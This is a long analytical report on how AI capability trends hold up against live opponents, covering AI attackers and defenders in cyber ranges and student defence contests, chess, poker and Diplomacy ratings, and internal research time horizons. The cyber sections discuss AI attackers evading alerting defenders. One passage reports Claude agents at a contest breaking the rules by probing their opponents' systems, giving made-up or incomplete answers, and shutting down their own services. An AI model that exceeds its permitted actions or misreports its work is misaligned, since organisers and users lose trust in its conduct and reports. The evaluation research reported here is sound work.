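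An invented example shows how much a penalty for alerts could change the results. Suppose a defender has a 2% chance of noticing each action and ends the attack once it notices one. An AI that completes 32 steps with one action each would escape notice 52% of the time. If it needed three tries at every step, it would take 96 actions and escape notice only 14% of the time. In an undefended range, both attacks would succeed, though the second would use more tokens. The large token budgets that lengthen time horizons so much in these tests could therefore be far less useful to an attacker who has to stay hidden.

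AISI likewise wrote in May that its results do not show how these abilities would translate to defended, real-world systems. It said it was adding active defences to its future tests.

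## Cyber contests against live opponents

Hacking tests give different results when someone is trying to stop the attack. To measure the difference, researchers have to run the same model on the same network with and without a defender, and very few have done so. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) did it in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker.

### The same attacker with and without a defender

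Opus 4.6 had an hour to break into simulated company networks and collect hidden pieces of text called flags. It then repeated the attack against AI agents defending the network, which ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. Both defenders produced almost the same results.

| Defence | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
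|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine barely helped, because the attacker could usually go through another machine with the same weakness. In one run on the larger network, the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defender, so differences of a flag or two are probably due to chance.

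The zeros provide little evidence about performance against adaptive opponents. The defenders had administrator access to the machines and finished their first round of security fixes within 15 minutes, while the attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to take its first flag even with no defender. The attacker therefore mostly faced a network that was already secured, which is closer to a fixed obstacle than to an opponent who responds. On the 30-machine network, the defenders also blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which at a real company would shut out customers as well as attackers.

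We also can't convert these scores into a level gap, because METR's fitted curve puts the time horizon infinitely far from the task's length when the success rate is 0% or 100%.

A more realistic exercise, from a company that trains military and government teams, gave a less lopsided result. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker progressed three times more slowly and compromised 45% fewer machines. With alias2-mini defending, it compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The smaller model detected the attack ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but then failed to change passwords and locked itself out. The attacker was the same model in both cases, so any time horizon calculated from this exercise would depend on which model was defending.

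In a second exercise from the same company, a defender reduced the number of machines the attacker compromised from 16 to zero. alias2-mini did as well there as Opus 4.6, largely because the network was already well protected.

AISI has not yet published a comparison of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute plans to add active defences, including real-time incident response.

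AISI's closest test to a contest against live defenders is a July 2026 exercise described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. AISI ran several models on a copy of its own cloud platform with the usual monitoring switched on. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour. AISI gave no success rates. The exercise shows how noticeable the models were, but because no defenders fought back, it doesn't show how well the models would cope with a response.

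*AgentCyberRange* (2026) found something similar on its own simulated networks. AI attackers could get past some defences on individual machines, but they left warning signs, and their results varied a lot from run to run.

### Keeping services running

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (October 2025) ran contests between two teams of AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each team received an identical computer with security holes. One agent on each team attacked the other team's computer while a second agent defended its own. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its services available. Defence is much easier for a team that can switch everything off, but here a team that did so lost points.

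The researchers held 23 contests of 15 minutes each, which gave 46 results for each role:

| Result | Share of the 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one hole | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a hole and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded about twice as often as attackers when fixing one security hole counted as success, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). The advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep every service running. They often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the hole, such as those for remote login. Twelve of the 23 contests were draws. Only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags, and the other eight went to the team that kept its own services up for longer.

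Balassone and colleagues see this as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers, but the evidence is weak because the sample is so small.

Attackers succeeded 28.3% of the time and defenders 23.9%, results compatible with anything from a 22-point advantage for attackers to a 14-point advantage for defenders. Even similar success rates wouldn't imply similar skill, because the defender starts with full control of its computer while the attacker starts with only an address.

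The match-by-match results give little sign that fixing holes kept attackers out. Attackers broke into 8 of the 25 computers whose defenders had fixed something and 5 of the 21 whose defenders hadn't. Some fixes may have come too late, and a computer with obvious holes is easier both to fix and to break into. Without contests against an undefended computer, we can't tell how much the defenders reduced the attackers' success. The agents weren't fully autonomous either, because people sometimes had to redirect them.

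### The 2026 collegiate final

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC), an annual US contest for university students, each team of up to eight takes over managing a fictional company's computer network and defends it against professional human attackers. Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), teams gain points for keeping services running and completing business tasks, and lose points for successful intrusions and service failures. They may not attack anyone else's systems.

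The 2026 final of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition ran online for 16 hours over 24 and 25 April, according to UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026). Ten student teams competed, along with a team of up to 32 Claude agents that worked with little help from Anthropic's staff. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the AI team came seventh out of 11. Dakota State University won, followed by the University of Virginia and Western Washington University (Dakota State University, *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title*, 2026).

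The agents finished ahead of four of the best student teams in the country, which is a respectable result. But placing is a rough measure of how well a team resists attackers, because much of the score comes from ordinary administration. NECCDL, which runs one of the regional contests, gives half its points for services and half for business tasks, and deducts up to 50% for intrusions, so a team that did everything else perfectly would keep half the points even after the maximum deduction.

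The teams also faced different opponents. There were about 30 attackers, with two to four assigned to each team, according to *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026) by qweary, one of the attackers. The AI team faced two veterans who relied heavily on their own AI agents and sometimes left the agents running while they went out for lunch. Magill, a student captain, writes in *CCDC* that students could use only a chatbot, while attackers could use AI without restriction. Magill also found the scoring opaque.

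At the Western regional contest a month earlier, the AI team of 30 to 40 Claude agents came fifth out of nine. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) describes the contest from the attackers' side. The agents answered more business tasks than all the student teams combined, by qweary's estimate, but the organisers judged over half of the answers nonsensical, made up or incomplete. The agents also kept their services running less reliably than most student teams did.

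The agents' strangest failure came after they printed a boastful letter to the attackers, who replied with a hint that some of the team's own files and services weren't what they seemed. The agents then began shutting down their own services to remove intruders they believed were there, and took a long time to recover. A fixed test would never have exposed this weakness, because the attackers found it by reading the agents' letter and answering it. The agents also broke the rules by probing the attackers' systems.

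Some failures had nothing to do with an opponent. At the same regional contest in 2025, Anthropic entered a Claude team that could never log on to one server because it showed every visitor an animated aquarium. The text of the animation filled the model's memory, and each new copy of Claude lost track of its task. Even so, the team's services withstood some attacks better than the student teams' services did.

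### Level and growth rate

In these contests, the AI defenders of spring 2026 ranked in the middle of a field of good student teams and clearly below the best. The results don't show how many hours of human work that performance corresponds to. Eight students working for 16 hours put in 128 hours in total, but the contest isn't a 128-hour task in METR's sense, because the students work in parallel and the contest ends after 16 hours however well anyone has done.

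It is also hard to say how much of the AI team's shortfall comes from having a live opponent. In 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in several contests made up of fixed puzzles. In one, Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges and came 30th out of 161 teams, a much better placing than its sixth out of nine at the Western regional. But it solved nothing in two of the hardest, even though it had no live attackers to deal with. A contest's difficulty and the strength of the other teams affect a placing at least as much as a live opponent does.

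The same-model comparisons better isolate a defender's effect on attackers, which ranges from none to complete prevention. The exercise in which Opus 4.6 lost 45% of its captured machines is probably the most useful, since neither side won outright. All of these attackers and defenders predate the models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range, so current models may perform quite differently.

The closest thing to a record of growth over time is the Western regional, where Claude teams came sixth out of nine in March 2025 and fifth out of nine in March 2026. Over roughly the same year, the best Claude model's time horizon on software tasks grew about twelvefold, from one hour to 12. Gaining only one place in the contest is almost no evidence of slow growth, because if the AI team had an even chance of beating each of its eight rivals, luck alone would typically move it by one or two places a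 year.

The contest also changed. In 2026 the organisers built their largest network yet, the student teams received Claude credits, and attackers used AI agents. The AI team didn't have to defend all the physical devices in either year, so both placings slightly overstate how well it did. An earlier qualifier in February 2025, where Claude came tenth out of 28, is even harder to compare, because the attackers went easier on Claude than on the students.

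Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that the company behind the contest platform has discontinued it, so the October 2025 study can't be repeated in its original form to measure change over time. They propose networks with AI defenders, partly because attackers and defenders would improve together and the test would never become too easy. But this would also hide growth, just as Elo ratings do when all the players improve together.

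An AI defender could serve as the fixed opponent needed to measure a growth rate. A frozen copy of Opus 4.6 could still respond to each intruder during a session, but unlike a human defender, it would learn nothing between contests. In the hour-long tests, one Opus 4.6 agent defending a whole network cost less than $3. Researchers could run several generations of attackers against it, many times each, on networks that take skilled people different amounts of time to break into against the same defender. Nobody appears to have published such a series, so there is still no measured doubling time for hacking against live opponents.

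## Chess, poker and Diplomacy

Board and card games provide the longest record of how language models do against an opponent. The rules stay the same and games are short, so researchers can test every new model on many games. Chess, poker and Diplomacy are hard for different reasons. Chess players see the whole board, while poker players have to guess each other's cards and can win with bad ones by bluffing. In Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, seven players make private deals and can break them.

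By one rough measure, language models have improved about as fast at chess as at software since early 2025. Their poker ratings have risen much more slowly, although luck hides some of the progress. Diplomacy has no comparable series of results.

### Chess

Language models have not improved steadily at chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a rating of about 1750, which is good club level, for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Some of the chat models that followed did much worse. On an early version of the LLM Chess website, from around the time of GPT-4o, Saplin reported that no language model had won a game against a program that moves at random. Each model played 30 games and could ask for a list of legal moves. They saw only the current position, which may have hurt them, since they probably learn chess largely from written records of whole games. In March 2025, every model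 in *SPIN-Bench* (2025) still lost every game to the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. The others lost 72% of their games by failing to give a valid reply, despite having three attempts and access to the list of legal moves. The strongest models then played a chess program with adjustable skill, 30 games at each setting. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, earned a rating of 758, slightly above the average for players on chess.com.

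The largest series of results comes from Kaggle Game Arena. For its first chess ranking, in August 2025, models received only text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal, according to Chessdom. Each pair played at least 40 games, and o3 won the accompanying exhibition tournament. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives results up to November 2026 for 39 models, which played 8,838 games of chess. It rates all the models together, so models from April 2025 and November 2026 are on the same scale. Each type of game has its own scale, with the weakest model at zero.

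| Model | Released | Chess | Poker | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 931 (880–970) | 333 (320–345) | 187 (176–198) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 50 (−41–114) | 352 (340–364) | 172 (161–184) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 1315 (1276–1347) | 187 (157–213) | 188 (179–199) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1437 (1400–1467) | 439 (418–458) | 246 (235–256) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 1648 (1608–1687) | not tested | 317 (303–331) |

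The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

The best model's chess rating rose by 384 points in the ten months from o3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by another 333 in the nine months from then to Gemini 4 Carbon. This is about 450 points a year, or between 410 and 490 allowing for the error bars. At that rate, today's best model would score 7% against the best model a year from now.

Individual companies' models improved much less evenly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 831 and 893, below the older o3, before GPT-5.5 scored 1245. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a software time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with less than two for o3, but came second from last at chess. The ratings imply that it would score under 1% against o3. Opus 4.6 used about a third as many tokens per move as o3, which may explain part of the gap, but GPT-6 Astra used about as few as Opus 4.6 and came third. Nine months after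 Opus 4.6, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1315.

Growth rates differ on other tests. On the LLM Chess leaderboard, the record rose from 1087 (GPT-5) to 1511 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), according to an April 2026 newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. Measured from o3's score of 758, the gain is about 900 points a year, twice Game Arena's rate over the same ten months, partly because o3 was running at low effort. A public rating list, chessbenchllm, puts Gemini 4 Carbon only 65 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two ratings are based on 13 and 18 games, so the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 230 points to a gain of 360.

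The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had models play 32 games each against eight fixed chess programs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received a rating of 2201. Starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1750 in 2023, growth would be under 200 points a year, though the two rating scales are only roughly comparable.

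Gemini 3.1 Pro has four chess ratings: 1315, 1511, 2178 and 2201. The rating scales have different reference points, and the test software gives models different amounts of help. LLM Chess lists the legal moves on request. On chessbenchllm, a model that plays an illegal move gets one more try and then forfeits the game. Such rules can affect results as much as strategy does. Chess games on Game Arena average about 42 moves per side, so a model that made an illegal move 2% of the time and got no second chance would finish only 43% of its games. Changes to Game Arena's software coincided with shifts of 20 to 101 points in eight models' overall ratings.

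### Poker

The best poker test for measuring growth uses a single, unchanging opponent. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), each model played 5,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to perfectly. The models could see which actions were legal and how much they could bet, but had no calculator. The researchers corrected the results for luck, which reduces the number of hands needed about tenfold.

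Poker players measure results in big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A strong professional wins about 5 per 100 hands. Against GTO Wizard AI:

| Player | Loss per 100 hands | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 136 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 16 | 3 |
| A player who always folds | 65 | 2 |

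GPT-4o did about as well as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3 did about as well as Slumbot, which won the 2018 computer poker championship and lost 19 per 100 hands to the same opponent. GPT-5.5 seems to have lost about 13 by May 2026, judging by Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL*, a results page whose units are poorly labelled. With a rule-based aid called PokerSkill, GPT-5.5 lost about 6. PokerSkill lost 13 without a language model.

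From GPT-4 to GPT-5.3, OpenAI's models reduced their poker losses to a near-perfect player by a factor of 8.5 in two years and nine months, halving them every 11 months. Over roughly the same period, the software time horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, doubling every five months. These rates don't show that poker skill grew half as fast, because losses to a near-perfect player can shrink only to about zero, while a time horizon has no upper limit.

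This opponent doesn't adapt, so the test leaves out a large part of poker. Provost and colleagues suspect that the models would be easy to exploit. After an opponent's opening raise, for example, GPT-5.3 raises again only with its very best cards. A person who noticed this could fold whenever it did so. GPT-5.3 also misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit.

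On Game Arena, 28 models played 29,932 poker matches of 100 hands each against one another. o3 is rated 333, GPT-5.2 is rated 363 and GPT-6 Astra leads with 439. From o3 to GPT-6 Astra, the poker rating rose 106 points in 17 months, or about 75 a year, while the chess rating rose 506 points.

Skill at chess is a poor guide to skill at poker. Gemini 3.1 Pro came seventh of 39 at chess and second from last at poker. Opus 4.6 was nearly the worst at chess but in the top half at poker. It is also unclear which model is best at poker. In *Poker Arena*, which ran 50 sessions of 1,000 hands with seven models, Opus 4.6 won the most chips but ranked fifth on an average of nine poker skills.

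### Diplomacy

The best-known AI for Diplomacy is Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. It combined a language model, which wrote messages to the other players, with a planning program that predicted everyone's moves and chose its own. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. But Meta built Cicero only for Diplomacy, so its results don't show how well general-purpose models would do.

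*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play Diplomacy. Each model played 20 games as France against the same opponents. Larger models scored higher on average. Error rates were 6–14%, which the paper describes as high but unsurprising for general chat models with no Diplomacy training.

The two best models were o3 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When players could negotiate, o3 scored 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2 (p = 0.79). When they couldn't, its lead was 3.1 points (p = 0.021). Twenty games are too few to tell whether o3 is the better tactician and negotiation cancels its advantage. The p-value for the games with negotiation implies that o3's lead in them could be anything from −4 to +5 points, a range that includes its 3.1-point lead without negotiation.

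Final scores may also miss what matters most in Diplomacy. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that many studies look at how games end and neglect the negotiations. It uses a language model to sort players' messages by tactic, then examines how the tactics relate to success.

Neither study covers several generations of models, and a search found no comparable result from 2026, so there is no growth rate for Diplomacy. The nearest substitute is a bargaining game on Game Arena, in which two models divide books, hats and basketballs without knowing how much the other values them. If they can't agree, both get nothing. Across 28,326 games, the top rating rose from 187 for o3 to 317 for Gemini 4 Carbon, or about 80 points a year. Unlike in Diplomacy, players have no chance to break a promise, because the game ends when they agree.

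### Game ratings beside software growth

The fairest comparison uses the same two models for both software and games. o3 had a software time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week in September 2026. The time horizon therefore doubled about 4.4 times in 17 months. With METR's average slope of 0.6, the odds of completing any given software task rose about 14-fold. Game ratings convert into odds of beating a given opponent in much the same way.

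| Task | Change from o3 to GPT-6 Astra | Increase in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Software | from 110 minutes to about 40 hours | 14-fold |
| Chess | 506 points | 18-fold |
| Poker, 100-hand matches | 106 points | 1.8-fold |
| Bargaining | 59 points | 1.4-fold |

By this measure, AI improved slightly faster at chess than at software tasks, and hardly improved at poker and bargaining. The poker figure depends heavily on match length, because the better player wins long matches more reliably. If a player has a small advantage in each hand, their expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of hands, n, but the swings due to luck grow only with √n.

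On these ratings, GPT-6 Astra should beat o3 in 65% of 100-hand matches. If hands are independent, it would win 78% of 400-hand matches, which would double its rating lead to about 216 points. With 1,800 hands per match, its lead would be 506 points, the same as in chess, even though neither model would be playing any better. The table therefore can't show that poker skill grew more slowly than chess skill.

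Ratings don't measure how long people take, so we can't convert them into hours without knowing how many points a person gains from each doubling of thinking time. If a chess player gained 140 points per doubling, an AI improvement of 450 points a year would mean that the time horizon doubled every 3.7 months, almost exactly the latest figure for software. If the player gained 70 points, the doubling time would be under two months. Nobody seems to have measured the gain per doubling for any of these tests.

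### The case for faster growth through self-play

Strategic skill could in principle grow faster than software skill, because an AI can practise games against itself. To train a model to write software, developers need a supply of tasks and reliable tests for each one, but for a game they need only the rules, which determine who won. The opponent also improves with the learner, so practice never becomes too easy.

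Self-play has worked extremely well for specialised programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess purely by playing against itself. Sereda's *LLMs and path autonomy* reports that it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. GTO Wizard AI learned poker from hundreds of millions of hands of self-play.

Self-play works best in games like chess and two-player poker. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy at least breaks even on average against anyone, so practice against a copy of itself also prepares an AI for unfamiliar opponents. Diplomacy offers no such guarantee, because the best move depends on what six other players expect. In 2021, Meta's researchers used only self-play to train an agent for a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. The agent was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game its style of play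 was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. For Cicero, Meta therefore combined self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human play.

Bhaskar and colleagues recently tested a language model, QUEEN, which has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. In each round of training, QUEEN suggests three moves in a chess position and analyses what would follow each one. A second language model combines the analyses into one explanation. QUEEN then trains on the explanations whose recommended lines Stockfish rates higher than QUEEN's original ones.

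Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster and about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. One round lowered the rating by 105 points, but with only 32 games per rating, a drop of that size could be chance. At the rate the best general models have improved on Game Arena, a gain of 915 points would take about two years.

QUEEN is only partly an example of self-play. Stockfish checked its training examples, and many of the positions came from games between people. QUEEN also contains a chess network that already played at a nearly superhuman level. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed that network from the first version, its rating fell from 1782 to 514. The seven rounds may mostly have taught the language model to use knowledge already in the chess network.

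Self-play is also expensive for large models, even though checking who won costs nothing. At public prices, a chess game on Game Arena cost about $8 and a 100-hand poker match about $35. At that rate, a million chess games would cost about $8 million. An AI company would pay less to run its own models, but it would still have to weigh that expense against spending more on software training.

### Whether the skill leaves the game

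The main objection to the self-play argument is that skill learned this way may be useless outside the game. QUEEN's skill didn't fully carry over to talking about chess. Its rating was more than 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its explanations scored 2.8 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts, while Sol's scored 3.6. Sol was also the judge, so the scores may be biased toward its own style.

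General-purpose models can also be good at one board game and bad at another. Claude Opus 5 won 54 games against GPT-5.6 Sol, drew one and lost 13 across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, but it lost all eight of their chess games. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest overall rating on Game Arena, came last of 39 at Dots and Boxes, a children's pencil-and-paper game. It used more than twice as many tokens per move in that game as any other model, so it may have had a technical problem, such as running out of time.

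Some evidence points the other way. In *SPIRAL*, a 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen by self-play on a miniature form of poker. Its results on maths and general reasoning tests improved by a little over 8%. Before this, the model had only been trained to predict text, and models at that stage can often gain from quite different kinds of reinforcement learning. The tests also measured reasoning rather than competing or negotiating, so they don't show whether strategic skill transferred.

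The self-play argument applies to work such as running a shop only if strategic skill carries over from games or developers can simulate the work itself. Longer games such as Civilization and StarCraft require more planning, but they still have fixed rules and a clear winner. A model trained on millions of simulated price wars might become superhuman at winning them, but it would have learned how the simulated customers and rivals behave. If real customers cared more about quality than the simulation assumed, further practice in the simulation could make the model worse at running the shop.

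## Research work whose success is slow or hard to check

Research projects have no opponent, but researchers may need months to find out whether an idea was good. Research is therefore a good place to study the effect of poor feedback on time horizons separately from the effect of an opponent. On real work inside OpenAI, the 80% time horizon in autumn 2026 was roughly 12 minutes, compared with more than six hours on benchmarks. Differences in measurement could explain much of that gap, and there is too little data to tell whether it is widening.

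Feedback can be late or unclear. The result of a bet on next year's election comes late but is clear, whereas an essay can be marked within minutes and two markers may still disagree. Nearly all the evidence on research work concerns unclear feedback, which is much quicker to study.

### METR's judgment tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks that depend on judgment. In the first, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

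These two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one that METR would use, but Newsroom America doesn't explain what that standard was. It seems safe to conclude that models improved over the year, but much less safe to say that they can now do this work.

The count of useful designs can't show how fast models are improving. It would stay at zero while designs went from hopeless to nearly good enough, then rise quickly once they passed the standard. The staff's verdicts, given a year apart, are more informative, but nobody can turn "clearly below" and "borderline above" into a doubling time.

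In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments. METR probably used a dataset from Cooper and colleagues (2026), *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, since METR (2026) had already used it in September as one of five tasks for evaluating Opus 5.5. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how it works. The dataset has 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including its overall quality, its strength and how central its target is to the position. The model reads the position, the critique and a marking guide, then gives its own seven scores. Its error on a reasonably clear critique is

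loss = 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|

where Δ is the difference between the model's score and the human rater's. If the model is off by 0.2 on overall quality and by 0.1 on everything else, its loss is 0.15. For critiques that the rater found unclear, only overall quality and clarity count, half each.

Newsroom America reports that models performed worse than humans on METR's version. This is decent evidence of a weakness, but the dataset measures agreement with a human rater, so a model that disagreed for good reasons would lose points. People who share the rater's background may also have an advantage.

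The dataset also shows how easily a judgment task can become a verifiable one. Once a person has supplied the ratings, a program can calculate the loss instantly, and a developer could train a model to reduce it. The model's scores might then rise quickly without it getting better at judging unfamiliar kinds of argument.

Neither task gives a time horizon. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

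### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, with weaker results. Its models did worse on tasks that employees assigned them than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives some of the figures. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained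 model.

Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons, then compared these benchmark-based predictions with OpenAI's internal results and similar ones from Google. At an 80% success rate, the predicted time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

We can work out the underlying times from another of Naam's comparisons. In it, the best models' 80% time horizon on 1 September is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, OpenAI's was about 12 minutes and Google's about 9 minutes.

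| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon on internal work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Prediction from benchmarks for the company's own model | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Level gap | 33-fold | 41-fold |
| Lag, if both double every 3.6 months | 18 months | 19 months |

The predictions for the companies' own models look reasonable. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that five points on the index matched roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began. GPT-5 scores 150 and has a 50% time horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra scores 166. The 16-point difference is 3.2 doublings, which puts Astra's 50% time horizon at about 33 hours. That is fairly close to the working week that METR's November update found. The corresponding 80% time horizon would be 6.6 hours.

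The 133-fold and 177-fold gaps are less convincing. With METR's usual slope, an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours means a 50% time horizon of about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks, but METR found about one week in its own update.

The 18-month lag also fits the older data. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of one hour on METR's tasks, so its 80% horizon was about 12 minutes. By this measure, OpenAI's agents did as well on the work of OpenAI's staff in October 2026 as the best model had done on METR's benchmark 20 months earlier.

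### How much of the gap comes from measurement

The gap is much smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of internal tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, which typically take about 2.8 hours, so their 50% time horizon on internal work was probably a little over two hours. The horizon predicted from benchmarks was 33 hours, about 15 times longer, which corresponds to a lag of 14 months.

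Just over two hours is about 3.4 doublings of 12 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.4 on internal work instead of METR's 0.6. With the shallower slope, agents fail a surprising number of short tasks, but their success also falls more slowly as tasks get longer. An agent should still complete about 20% of tasks that take three working days, so OpenAI's claim about its research intern can be true even with an 80% time horizon of 12 minutes.

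One reason agents fail short tasks could be that some tasks are impossible. An employee may ask for a file that no longer exists or forget to mention something essential. METR's suite should contain very few tasks like this, because METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified. Impossible tasks have a much larger effect on the 80% time horizon than on the 50% one. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of ten hours on tasks that can be done, with METR's usual slope:

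| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% time horizon | Measured 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | None |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on very short tasks. This would make its 80% time horizon look five times shorter, even though its abilities were unchanged. A share of 10% would still make the horizon look 2.2 times shorter, so the share of impossible tasks in OpenAI's data would matter a great deal. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

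The human times may also not be comparable. METR's times come from newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers when Kwa and colleagues compared them. If OpenAI's task lengths are what its own researchers would need, a 12-minute OpenAI task might take one of METR's contractors 1 to 3.5 hours. That alone would shrink the 33-fold gap to about twofold to sevenfold.

The gap still matters to an employer after this correction. A company that hands a task to an AI saves the time of its own experienced staff, so an agent that can reliably replace 12 minutes of their work is worth about 12 minutes of their time per task, however long a newcomer would take.

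Stricter grading probably explains some of the rest of the gap. METR has found that agents' results are substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A colleague might still send back code that passes every test. This part of the gap reflects a real weakness, and it is the part most closely tied to unclear feedback.

Anthropic's lead over the two companies in the comparison, which Naam also considers, can't be large enough to matter much. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by three points on the software version of Epoch AI's index, which is about 0.6 doublings, or a factor of 1.5.

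All of this is consistent with METR's view, which expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Naam's criticism applies better to forecasts that treat the software time horizon as the length of the projects that AI can take over in any job.

The choice between the 50% and 80% time horizons matters more for this kind of work than for ordinary coding. If failures are obvious, a researcher can discard them and try again, so an agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful. Some OpenAI researchers run up computing bills of up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. But if checking an hour of work takes another hour, an agent that succeeds on only half its attempts saves no time. The work that is hardest to check needs the most reliable agents, and the gap is widest for that work.

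### Slower growth or a lower level

Naam argues that the gap is also growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continued, internal work would fall further behind every year, so a forecast that assumes a fixed lag would be wrong.

Four months is too short to establish this. A time horizon should grow 2.2-fold in four months at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, and 1.5-fold at the older doubling time of seven months. With a slope of 0.4, raising the success rate on short tasks from 80% to 85% would lengthen the 80% time horizon 1.8-fold, so a few unusually awkward requests in October could make fast growth look slow.

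Researchers were also giving agents increasingly complex tasks, and the agents were succeeding at them more often, according to OpenAI's September report. If a two-hour task in October was harder than a two-hour task in June, success rates would understate how much the agents had improved. A fair test would give each new model the same sample of tasks from June.

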